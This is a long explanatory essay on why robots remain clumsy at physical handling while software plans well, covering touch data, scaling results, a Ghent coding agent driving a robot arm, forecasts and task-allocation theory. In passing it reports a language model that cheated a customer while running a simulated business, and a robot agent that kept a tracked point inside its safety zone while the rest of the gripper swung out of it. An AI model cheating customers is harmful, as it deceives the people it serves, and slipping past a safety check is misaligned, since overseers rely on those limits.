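People deal with much of this by feel. Rodney Brooks, whose research group at MIT built humanoids for years and whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robots will have to do the same. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises Tesla and Figure AI for trying to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people at work.

His argument starts from the successes of machine learning. Programs learned to transcribe speech from examples, but engineers first processed the sound with methods descended from telephony, where they had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image recognition and language models also rely on preparation that people designed. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Cameras and microphones record sights and sounds, but there is no established way to record a touch, store it and play it back to somebody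 else. Videos of people folding shirts therefore leave out the forces, no matter how many are collected.

Brooks uses films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table and takes about four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors for light pressure, out of some 17,000 in the hand.

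The films show that touch makes a practised person much faster. They are weaker evidence about machines, because the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost that feeling. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Brooks's post and added that a program might learn the task from quite different signals. The woman also lit the match eventually, though she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

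Later results partly contradict Brooks. Benjie Holson expected two of the chores in his robot Olympics, turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, lets the program estimate force from how things deform, such as the knife bending and the bread flattening. He says that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without touch.

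But those robots failed nearly half the time on average. They had also learned from recordings of their own movements, made while human operators steered them through each chore again and again, rather than from videos of people. The results therefore don't refute Brooks's narrower claim that ordinary video of human hands won't produce human dexterity. A camera is also no help with one of his everyday examples, reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object by feel.

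Sometimes the robot doesn't know an object's condition. Food may have dried onto a plate or may still wipe off, and a jar lid may be loose or stuck. Rivière and Denain give the example of a dishwasher that is nearly full when the robot expects an empty one. A hidden fact can also cause a problem that only becomes apparent later. Physical Intelligence describes a robot that struggled to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it had picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle several movements earlier.

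### Skills that nobody wrote down

A recipe that calls for spreading peanut butter leaves out how far to tilt the knife and when to ease off so that the bread doesn't tear, because every reader can do this and almost none could explain it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) centres its explanation of Moravec's paradox on tacit knowledge. It argues that the paradox is largely due to missing data, because language models learned from what people wrote and nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan.

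Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robot programs need video paired with the matching motor commands, which is much scarcer. In August 2025, the largest such collection he knew of held about one year of data, which operators had gathered in slightly less than a year by steering robots by remote control. At that rate, matching the vision-language data would take about 100,000 years.

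Goldberg's figure depends on the assumptions that a capable robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text, that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of folding towels, and that nobody speeds up the data collection. The last assumption is plainly false, and he uses the figure to argue for collecting data faster. The first two are guesses. A robot might need much less data if it starts from a model that can already recognize a towel, or more if every new kitchen brings new problems.

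Two cheaper sources could in principle fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting the exact three-dimensional path of a finger from flat images is extremely difficult. Simulation can produce any amount of practice and works well for robots that fly or walk, but it is unreliable for handling objects because it gets the contact slightly wrong. For example, if a simulated glass is a little less slippery than a real one, a robot can learn a grip that always works in simulation but drops the real glass.

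Robot developers have since responded by collecting much more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of recorded handling, about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per calendar year. Collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years at that rate, or about eleven if the rate doubled every year. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, roughly what the stated rate implied.

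More data seems to help. Generalist found that a program's error in predicting the next movement falls in proportion to *D*^(−*α*), where *D* is the amount of training data. If *α* were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 7 per cent, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Holson similarly says that each step towards coping with new surroundings seems to take ten times as much data. Generalist also found that the variety and quality of the data mattered more than its volume.

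In April the company announced a successor. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each. Versions without earlier general training averaged 19 per cent. These are the company's own results on tasks it selected, and it acknowledges that other tasks fell short. The general training used no robot data. Its data came from cheap devices worn by people doing everyday activities, so it lacked the motor commands that Goldberg's definition requires, yet the training evidently helped. Whether this is also evidence against Brooks depends on what the devices record besides pictures and movement, which the announcement doesn't specify.

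Physical Intelligence isolated the effect of earlier robot experience by training an ordinary vision-language model on the same chore data as its own robot model. The ordinary model never completed a task and on average got 9 per cent of the way through. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper with authors from the same company, reports that videos of people begin to help once a model has trained on enough different robots, places and tasks. Human video alone was hard to learn from, which is close to what Brooks would expect.

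Goldberg doesn't dispute that training robots on large amounts of data will eventually succeed. To collect that data, he recommends putting robots to work now, using conventional engineering wherever learning is still too unreliable, and recording everything they do. Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this advice, and the data comes largely from one kind of job. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect faster progress, with humanoids trained on large amounts of data performing surgery or serving as butlers within a few years.

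### Bodies, energy and time

Some failures come from hardware rather than data. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robot hands are still two parallel jaws or a suction cup.

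Russ Tedrake of MIT disagrees and says that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". He points out that the same machines become very capable when a person steers them remotely. This is a good test because it changes the controller but not the body. It shows that many failures come from control, although no operator could get that gripper into the sleeve. After practising on a real network cable, a Physical Intelligence robot plugged it in using less than half the time it needed under human control.

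The problems of weight and energy are harder to solve. A heavy arm is difficult to stop, and its energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Walking robots are more dangerous. Human tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, but humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Since it also falls twice as far, the fall releases sixteen times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, which is too far for it to help somebody out of bed.

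Physical tasks also limit how long a machine has to respond. A planning program can run for a minute and still produce a good route, but a glass knocked off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.39 seconds. To catch it, a robot has to notice it, choose a movement and carry it out in that time. Working faster makes each of these steps harder. Generalist lists blurred images, changed friction and less time to compute as consequences.

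### Why calculation escapes these problems

The rules of chess fit on a page and determine exactly where every piece stands after a move. A routing program can check a route by adding up its distances, which takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. It can try millions of routes overnight and discard the bad ones before any parcel leaves the depot.

Robot practice has none of these advantages. When Physical Intelligence's robot learned to plug in the network cable, the two-hour session produced 15 minutes of data, with the rest of the time taken up by resetting the scene and other overheads. A person has to judge whether a shirt is properly folded, or another program does, and that program can also be wrong. If the robot tears the shirt, it can no longer practise on it.

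These advantages apply to closed tasks, though, not to all thinking. A language model running a business can't rerun a month to see whether a different price would have sold more, and it can't undo cheating a customer. Designing AI tests also has no written rules or quick check, and the models METR tried did badly at it. If easy checking and retrying explain why machines calculate so well, we should expect them to be much weaker at open-ended management, which is part of directing a team.

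### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance of finishing is *p*^20.

| Success per step | Whole job, no retries |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
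| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A robot that looks competent at every movement can therefore fail to complete most jobs. If it notices every failure and gets one more attempt at the same odds, its chance of finishing the job rises from 36 to about 95 per cent. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. Generalist's robot does something like this when it knocks a washer out of position, putting the washer down and taking hold of it again.

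A robot must notice a failure before it can retry, and one that catches only half its failures finishes 59 per cent of the time. The second attempt's chance of success must also be independent of the first failure, and often it isn't. If the robot has misjudged where the cup handle is, it will probably miss again for the same reason. In the espresso machine example, the steps aren't independent either, because a bad grasp at one step causes the failure at a later one.

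Retrying also works only if the first failure leaves the robot able to try again. If the robot drops the glass and it breaks, the robot cannot make a second attempt at lifting it, and there is now broken glass among the plates. If one of the 20 steps is like this, the 95 per cent chance of success falls to 91. Software developers avoid this problem by saving a working version before they change anything, but a robot cannot restore a kitchen to an earlier state.

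### Moving without handling

Robots that only have to get from one place to another do much better than robots that handle things, although both have motors, batteries and imperfect sensors. Delivery robots are already deployed, while household robots are mostly experimental. This is what we would expect if controlled contact is the main obstacle. Handling things is also harder to train. Developers teach robots to walk through many attempts in simulation and then transfer the result to a real machine, but the same method often fails for manipulation.

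Contact seems to be hard mainly when small errors matter and the object can move, bend or break. Walking also involves constant contact, but the floor usually stays where it is, a foot can land a centimetre off target, and the next step can correct the last. Motors developed by Sangbae Kim at MIT also helped robots walk. They yield under impact, so a robot could make mistakes without breaking, and they turn electric current into force so predictably that they double as force sensors. Going through a door combines walking with handling an object that moves. Jonathan Hurst, co-creator of Agility Robotics' Digit, a humanoid with years of development behind it, answered "Not reliably" when asked whether it could handle any stairs or doorway.

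Navigation has other advantages that complicate the comparison. Roads have lanes, signs and written rules, and companies can map them in advance. Even so, Holson couldn't buy a ride from Waymo until 2024, though the company was testing cars on roads in 2009. Driving mistakes can't be undone either, and remote staff still help the cars through unfamiliar situations. Physical jobs therefore remain difficult even when avoiding contact makes them easier.

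Warehouse robots can handle objects all day partly because companies changed the objects to make contact simpler. Brooks describes how soft packaging and suction cups developed together, until suction became the easiest way to grab a soft parcel. A suction cup needs no finger placement and little judgement about grip. These changes are what one would expect if contact was the difficulty.

### A coding agent with a robot arm

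In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) at Ghent University used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to plan and carry out physical work with a robot arm that had a two-jawed gripper and a wrist camera. The model, which is small enough to run on one workstation, wrote programs to find objects and move the arm, ran them, checked the results and corrected its code.

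The tasks used toys for small children. The agent had to stack nesting cups or line them up by size, push blocks through matching holes, and put rings on a rod in order. For each toy, it had written instructions for one version of the task, such as putting the red cylinder in the round hole, and then had to handle other versions, such as the yellow block or the green prism. Many of the instructions covered know-how that people don't normally put into words, including how to tell a good grip from a bad one. The researchers had worked this out and written it down with the help of another AI system.

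It completed 30 of 45 trials without human help: 20 of 25 with the cups, 7 of 15 with the shape sorter and 3 of 5 with the rings. It was slow, mostly because the model spent so much time reasoning. The quickest cup task took over three minutes and the longest successful sorter trial took about an hour. When the researchers moved the objects and asked for the same task again in the same session, it took half as long. Each task had only five trials, so the totals are more informative than the differences between tasks.

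The failures had three sources, and several trials involved more than one of them:

- **Perception.** The agent took the rectangular hole for the square one, read a standing prism as lying on its side, and judged a pink ring larger than a white one because it had looked from an angle.
- **Reasoning.** It held on to mistaken assumptions. In one trial it adjusted either the angle of the wrist or its position for forty minutes but never both together. In another it measured the gap around a cube in nine different ways without checking whether it had the right hole.
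- **Ignorance of its own body.** The safety software tracked only the point between the fingertips. Twice the agent turned the gripper in mid-air so that this point stayed within the permitted area while the rest of the gripper swung towards the arm or the table. It also came down on a cup with the jaws closed.

The retry calculation doesn't hold when attempts aren't independent, as the cube trial shows. The agent kept pushing the cube at the wrong hole, harder each time, until the arm shut itself down. Retrying worked in other trials. When the jaws closed further than the object's width allowed, the agent treated this as a miss and tried again. In 10 of the 30 successful trials, it recovered from a false assumption.

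The researchers had a separate program handle some of the physical contact, because the language model would have been too slow to control each movement. The program lowered the arm in small steps, stopped when it detected resistance and limited the force of the grip. The toys were also rigid and hard to break, and the table was uncluttered. Even under those conditions, the agent needed more information about the scene and about itself. Talwar and colleagues suggest giving it a simulation that includes its own body, or a second camera that shows the arm.

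## Is the gap a general law, and how long will it last?

Difficulties with touch, missing data and irreversible mistakes explain much of why robots are clumsy in 2026. These are engineering problems, which engineers sometimes solve quickly. Moravec thought the gap had a deeper cause in how the brain evolved. If he was right, people will keep the physical work in mixed teams for a long time, and we could predict which jobs machines will take next from which ones people find hard.

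### A billion years of practice

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes Moravec's explanation from *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. He called abstract reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

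The argument is most persuasive as a point about effort. Tree-dwelling animals that judged branches well fell less often and left more descendants, until judging a branch took no conscious effort, though it still takes a great deal of computation. Long division feels hard because our ancestors never needed it, but it takes so little computation that a pocket calculator can do it. How hard a task feels therefore depends on how well the brain is suited to it, and is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. An engineer building a robot has to supply all of that computation, including the part that people do without noticing.

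On this account, machines should match people first at recent skills and last at ancient ones. The record fits this prediction only loosely. People recognise voices and objects with abilities far older than arithmetic, yet, as Brooks recounts, programs learned to transcribe speech and label images within the past two decades. Machines have not mastered law or business management, which are recent inventions. Moravec could reply that managers rely on an ancient skill, judging other people's motives, but nearly every job includes some ancient skill, so that reply would let the theory explain almost any result.

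The head start may also come partly from childhood. Scientific American quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as estimating that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. If four years of looking and touching provide most of the skill, a machine with the right data might also acquire it in a few years. But a child learns with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so LeCun's estimate can't establish how much of the skill comes from those four years.

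### Does reasoning need the older abilities?

Narayanan first objects that reasoning was never as easy for machines as Moravec thought. Moravec was thinking of programs like STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks in a required arrangement by applying rules to symbols. Such programs do well at chess and other closed tasks but fail on real-world problems. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which followers of Moravec consider easy for people and hard for machines.

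Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath. Moravec had written that reasoning works only because older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. In chess, the rules can take the place of that knowledge, but a manager deciding whether a tired crew can finish a job tonight has no such rules to rely on.

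Language models are a problem for the strong version of this objection because they picked up a good deal of common sense from text alone. Brooks, who has argued for decades that intelligence needs a body, admits that their success made his head spin. Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. They argue that a program's symbols must get their meaning from something outside the program that behaves consistently, but that this could be the internet as well as a physical place such as a kitchen. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Their conclusion depends largely on this definition, which doesn't mention a body.

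Their example is a small minotaur team. A language model must make a set amount of money online in a fixed time, for instance by selling code. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past the checks that keep bots off websites, but must follow instructions and contribute no ideas. This seems feasible, since one language model has already run a simulated vending-machine business at a profit, though it cheated a customer. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body. Such intuition matters more in a warehouse than online, because a planner that has never lifted anything may not foresee that a heavy box will crush the one below it. It could still learn this from breakage records if the warehouse keeps them.

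Arvind Narayanan also claims that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and science is "still very much unsolved". The 2026 results support him on replacement. When models designed tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and human researchers still control the research at Anthropic. But AI has sped up Anthropic's research considerably, so "very much unsolved" understates how much of an expert's work models can already do.

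His explanation for the limits fits the results well. He suggests that AI reasoning may lack verifiers, meaning fast and accurate ways to check an answer. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. Models have improved most at coding, where a program can check the work. He also suggests that a model can't get far ahead of the knowledge available in the world, so better reasoning about medicine would soon be limited by what medicine hasn't yet discovered.

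Both limits also apply to people. They are reasons to doubt that machines will soon be far better than human managers, but not that machines can equal them. An employer might be satisfied with a machine that manages as well as a person and costs less.

### A hundred tasks

Narayanan's second objection is that the paradox may reflect which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They give little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Soccer is a good test of progress because it is easy for people and hard for machines, while web search is a valuable product because it is easy for machines and hard for people.

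Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of four groups, and researchers discuss only five from each of the two groups in which people and machines match.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 tasks, of which researchers discuss 5 | 25 tasks, all discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 25 tasks, all discussed | 25 tasks, of which researchers discuss 5 |

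In the full set, knowing that a task is hard for people does not help predict whether it is hard for machines, because the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. When half the tasks are easy and half hard for each side, as here, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and machines match minus the share on which they differ. For the full set, that is 50/100 − 50/100 = 0. For the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, it is 10/60 − 50/60, or about −0.67. Somebody who knew only those 60 could guess that whatever people find hard is easy for machines and be right 83 per cent of the time. The same guess would be right half the time on the full set, although no task has changed.

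The calculation shows only that selection could produce the whole pattern. The groups of 25 are invented, and nobody has a list of all tasks from which to count the real groups. Narayanan says that nobody has tested the paradox by taking a sample of tasks, rating their difficulty for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Until somebody does, the paradox is a poor basis for predicting what machines will learn next.

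The case for minotaurs does not depend much on whether the gap is a general law. A warehouse manager deciding whether to automate picking needs to know how robots compare with human pickers at that job, not at soccer or the stock market. Robots may handle the warehouse's goods badly while software schedules its orders well, even if there is no such gap in other tasks.

Sorting tasks into easy and hard can hide whether a person or a machine does a given task better, which is what a team needs to know. Narayanan notes that researchers have strong mathematical reasons to think a large family of problems, the NP-complete problems, will always be hard for computers. One of them is deciding whether a van has a route through its stops shorter than a given length. By this standard routing is hard for both people and machines, but a routing program easily beats a human dispatcher.

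The selection argument does apply to the evidence that people use to measure the gap. Holson chose the chores in his robot Olympics because robots couldn't yet do them, and METR needs tasks that the best models still fail. Neither set is a fair sample of anyone's job. A real workplace also has dull tasks, such as scanning barcodes, that researchers rarely write about because machines have done them for years.

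### How computer vision caught up

Computer vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan points out that people stopped citing it after about 2012 or 2013, when machines suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The improvement came from deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but needed graphics processors to make them work. Narayanan concludes that it is false comfort to assume robotics will improve slowly just because it has been hard so far.

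Brooks describes the same pattern over a longer period in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Researchers published the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943 and had settled by 1960 on the kind still in use. These models became the main method for labelling images in 2012, after people had declared the approach dead many times. A breakthrough that looks sudden can therefore depend on decades of work that most people had dismissed.

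How close robot hands are to such a breakthrough depends on how much of that work is already done. Generalist's robots needed only about an hour of robot data to learn each new job, which suggests that some of the work is done. But the hands themselves have improved slowly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that suction grippers have become much better at picking from jumbled piles since 2018, while hands with jointed fingers have improved very little and machine learning hasn't sped this up. Vision researchers could use processors already sold for video games, but roboticists may have to invent the hand as well as the program that controls it.

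The breakthrough in vision was also narrower than it first appeared. It let programs name the objects in a photograph, but the robot programs that Guru and colleagues tested in 2026 often reached for the wrong object in a cluttered scene. Perhaps handling will improve just as unevenly, with robots becoming good with parcels years before they can dress a child.

### Forecasts for robot hands

Brooks is among the most pessimistic forecasters. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He reasons that no laboratory has come close to real dexterity, and that it takes years more to turn a solid demonstration into a useful product.

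Apart from the lack of touch data, he thinks developers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. Most robot programs learn a policy, a rule that turns what the sensors detect now into the next movement. People often seem to follow a plan instead and use touch to adjust it. For example, someone feeling for keys at the bottom of a bag pushes the wallet aside and keeps searching.

In his January scorecard, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He had predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and he kept those dates in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He also reported that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered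 home with steps.

His record deserves some weight. He reviews his forecasts every January and has found that he was slightly too optimistic overall. But he scores them himself, and in many he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year, so they count as right no matter how much later it happens. His company also makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he describes investors asking why they should fund it when humanoids are coming.

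Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot developers, told journalists in March 2025 that this was a "few-years-away problem" and not a five-years-away one, according to Scientific American. That implies success before March 2030, but without a specific task or success rate, it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

UBTech's target is easier to check. The company wants its Walker humanoids to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027, up from the 30 to 50 per cent that Jacobs reports. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) adds that UBTech delivered 500 factory humanoids in 2025 and aimed to make 10,000 by the end of 2026. The company also hoped to develop a multifunctional hand in 2026. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists dexterity and motion control as further obstacles.

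An analyst quoted in VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* says that 80 per cent of human efficiency may be enough, because robots don't need breaks or holidays. At that rate, a robot working 20 hours a day would do 16 hours' worth of human work, or two eight-hour shifts. But the target is for controlled factory jobs such as stacking boxes, so reaching it would be weak evidence of skill at general manipulation.

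Surveys are more optimistic than Brooks but also vaguer. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports an industry survey in which 53.7 per cent of respondents expected "high-level adaptive autonomy" within five years, meaning robots that adjust to new tasks and places without constant human control. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would go on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. They cited progress in research, Chinese government support and falling prices. A robot could meet these conditions and still struggle with a jar lid, so these forecasters and Brooks could both be right.

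Robots are still far from meeting an older forecast. In a survey reported in The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023), AI experts estimated that robots could do 39 per cent of domestic tasks by 2033, averaged over 17 chores. Grocery shopping had the highest figure, perhaps because software can order food without any physical handling. Three years later, robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to Ticong.

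Expert opinion can also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that its panel raised its expectations of how much AI would affect society by 2040 in the nine months between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The question covered AI as a whole, not this gap specifically.

Warehouse pickers could lose their jobs long before anyone builds a humanlike hand. Brooks himself expects large markets for special-purpose grippers, each designed for one kind of object, such as fruit or clothing. A warehouse needs a machine to handle only the goods it stocks, and it can change their packaging to suit the machine.

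Adoption takes time as well. Narayanan points out that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. Planning software will probably spread faster than robots, because copies cost almost nothing and most workplaces already have computers. Even if robots catch up in the laboratory, a typical workplace could spend many years with the software to direct its staff but not the robots to replace them.

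### Will better reasoning help robots catch up?

Robot developers are already using advances in AI reasoning. The Robot Report (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to the company, the model reasons before it acts and can transfer what it learns on one robot body to another. Such reasoning should help when a robot fails because it misunderstands the scene, as the coding agent at Ghent did when it kept pushing a cube at the wrong hole.

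The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, supervision by a language model made a robot program worse at familiar tasks but led to some successes on new ones. Reasoning seems to help most when something is unfamiliar, which is also when robots need the most help. It can't overcome physical limits, such as a gripper too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

AI can also speed up robotics by doing some of the engineers' work, such as writing control programs and building simulations. Suppose half the time on a robotics project goes on design and programming, and the other half on building hardware and running physical trials. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the project would still take 55 per cent of the original time, and even instant design and programming would only halve the total. A company can shorten the physical half by running more robots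 at once, but that costs money, and somebody has to reset the scenes between trials.

Better reasoning would improve machine planning too, so the gap could widen even as robots improve. This is less likely on closed tasks. Once a program has found the shortest delivery route, better reasoning can't shorten it, so any further change in the gap has to come from the robots. On open planning tasks, both machine planning and robots' physical skill can still improve a lot.

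### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Measuring the gap would require several years of planning and physical work results from the same workplace. In a warehouse, the planning ratio, *P*, could be the number of orders shipped under the software's schedule divided by the number the same staff ship under a human planner's. The physical ratio, *M*, would be the number of items a robot picks per hour divided by the number a person picks, at the same error rate. The gap narrows if *P*/*M* falls.

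Suppose *P* is 1.5 and *M* is 0.4, so *P*/*M* is 3.75. If *M* doubled to 0.8 while *P* stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.9. If *P* also doubled, the ratio would remain 3.75, even though the robots had improved just as much. For the picker's job, *M* and the robot's cost matter more than the ratio.

The tasks should come from a list of everything the staff do in a week, to avoid the selection problem. The tests should measure reliability, speed, cost and transfer, the four criteria Rivière and Denain use to judge robots. Brooks writes in his January scorecard that whenever humanoid makers demonstrate manipulation in person, somebody is steering the robot remotely, so the tests should also record how many minutes of human help each robot needs per hour of work.

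Transfer would be the most informative of these measures. Higher scores on tests without practice, like the one by Guru and colleagues, would be better evidence that the gap is closing than another 99 per cent score on a job the robot had practised. The evidence would be stronger still if independent testers chose the objects after training ended.

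## How do designers decide which tasks go to people and which to machines?

Engineers call the problem of deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines function allocation. Even if designers knew exactly how well robots pick items and how well software plans, they would still need a rule for dividing the work. The case for minotaurs rests on the assumption that each task should go to whoever does it best. Psychologists set out a version of that rule in 1951, and their successors have argued about it ever since.

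### The Fitts list

The rule comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. It listed six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines appeared to surpass people. The human abilities included the "ability to improvise and use flexible procedures", the "ability to reason inductively" and the "ability to exercise judgment". The machine abilities included the "ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks", as well as calculating, responding quickly, applying great force and doing many things at once.

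Several entries on Fitts's list are out of date. He counted storing large amounts of information for years as a human strength, but databases now do it better. He also listed inductive reasoning, which means drawing a general rule from many cases and is roughly what machine learning does. METR's results suggest that his entry on judgement is less out of date.

The list leaves manual skill off the human side, which seems odd today. Fitts and his colleagues knew that flying took skilled hands, but they set the subject aside and assumed that pilots had the skill. A designer who followed the list literally would keep people for planning that needs judgement, and would find no advice about picking, the job that people have in fact kept.

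Fitts warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, but he was firmer in rejecting the common idea that people should monitor machines. People who watch for something that rarely happens grow bored and sometimes fall asleep, so he proposed that machines monitor people instead. Equipment would, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. On railways, men already kept the traffic moving while automatic equipment did most of the work of preventing collisions.

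### Comparable or complementary?

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued against assigning tasks by comparing people with machines. Two engineers had complained that ten years of work had produced nothing better than the list of what each does best, and Jordan thought the comparison was the reason. To make it, he argued, a designer has to describe a person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed, force or error rate. But if that description captures the work, an engineer can build a machine to do it, and the person is no longer needed. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary instead. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so designers should look for a combination that uses the strengths of both.

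Warehouse picking is a problem for Jordan's argument that a machine can replace a person at any task where the two can be compared. A company can compare how many items a person and a robot pick in an hour without knowing how the person's fingers do it, yet for decades nobody could build a robot to replace the person. Jordan was right about tasks whose method somebody can write down, such as routing.

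Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, also object that designers compare people with machines by standards that suit machines and rarely favour people. They argue that designers treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although this variation keeps a system going in conditions the designers didn't imagine.

They are less fair to Fitts, whom they quote as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", as if he wanted to make people more like machines. The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, which Morris Viteles quoted in his foreword to the 1951 report. Viteles went on to say that psychologists were increasingly accepting the opposite principle, that "machines should be made for men".

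### Whatever is left over

Many designers automate whatever they can without comparing people and machines, and leave the rest to people. This approach is known as the leftover principle. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't think how to automate. The operator can end up with an "arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

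This rule can give different results from the one behind the Fitts list. Designers give a task to a machine as soon as the machine is good enough and cheap enough, even if a person does it better, so they can choose a humanoid robot that works at half human speed. People get the remaining tasks, such as watching screens for rare faults, whether or not those tasks suit them.

Picking seems to have been left to people because, until recently, no machine could do it reliably. If so, they will keep the job only until a robot can do it adequately, even if the robot is no better at it than they are.

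### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list treats each task as belonging wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a scale of levels in between while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The version that engineers usually cite has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
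3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

C-RAM is at level 5 of the scale because an operator presses a button to let it fire at an incoming rocket. A warehouse is harder to place because its software sends a picker to the next shelf without human approval, which puts it near the top of the scale, but a person still does most of the handling.

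Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by separating four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level. In a warehouse with human pickers, the division might look like this:

| Stage | Machines | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
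| Gathering information | Scanners record stock and orders | Pickers notice a leaking bottle | High |
| Analysis | Software predicts how long each route will take | Pickers judge whether the other bottles are fit to sell | High |
| Decision | Software chooses who goes to which shelf next | Managers set delivery targets and handle exceptions | High |
| Action | Robots carry some shelves to a table | Pickers lift out the goods and pack them | Low |

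The leaking bottle shows why the stages are useful. The picker has information that the software lacks, but if the handheld device only lets them confirm a pick, the software will keep sending people to the spoiled stock. A designer could add a button that lets pickers mark goods as damaged and skip them. This would give people a larger part in gathering information and making decisions without changing who does the lifting.

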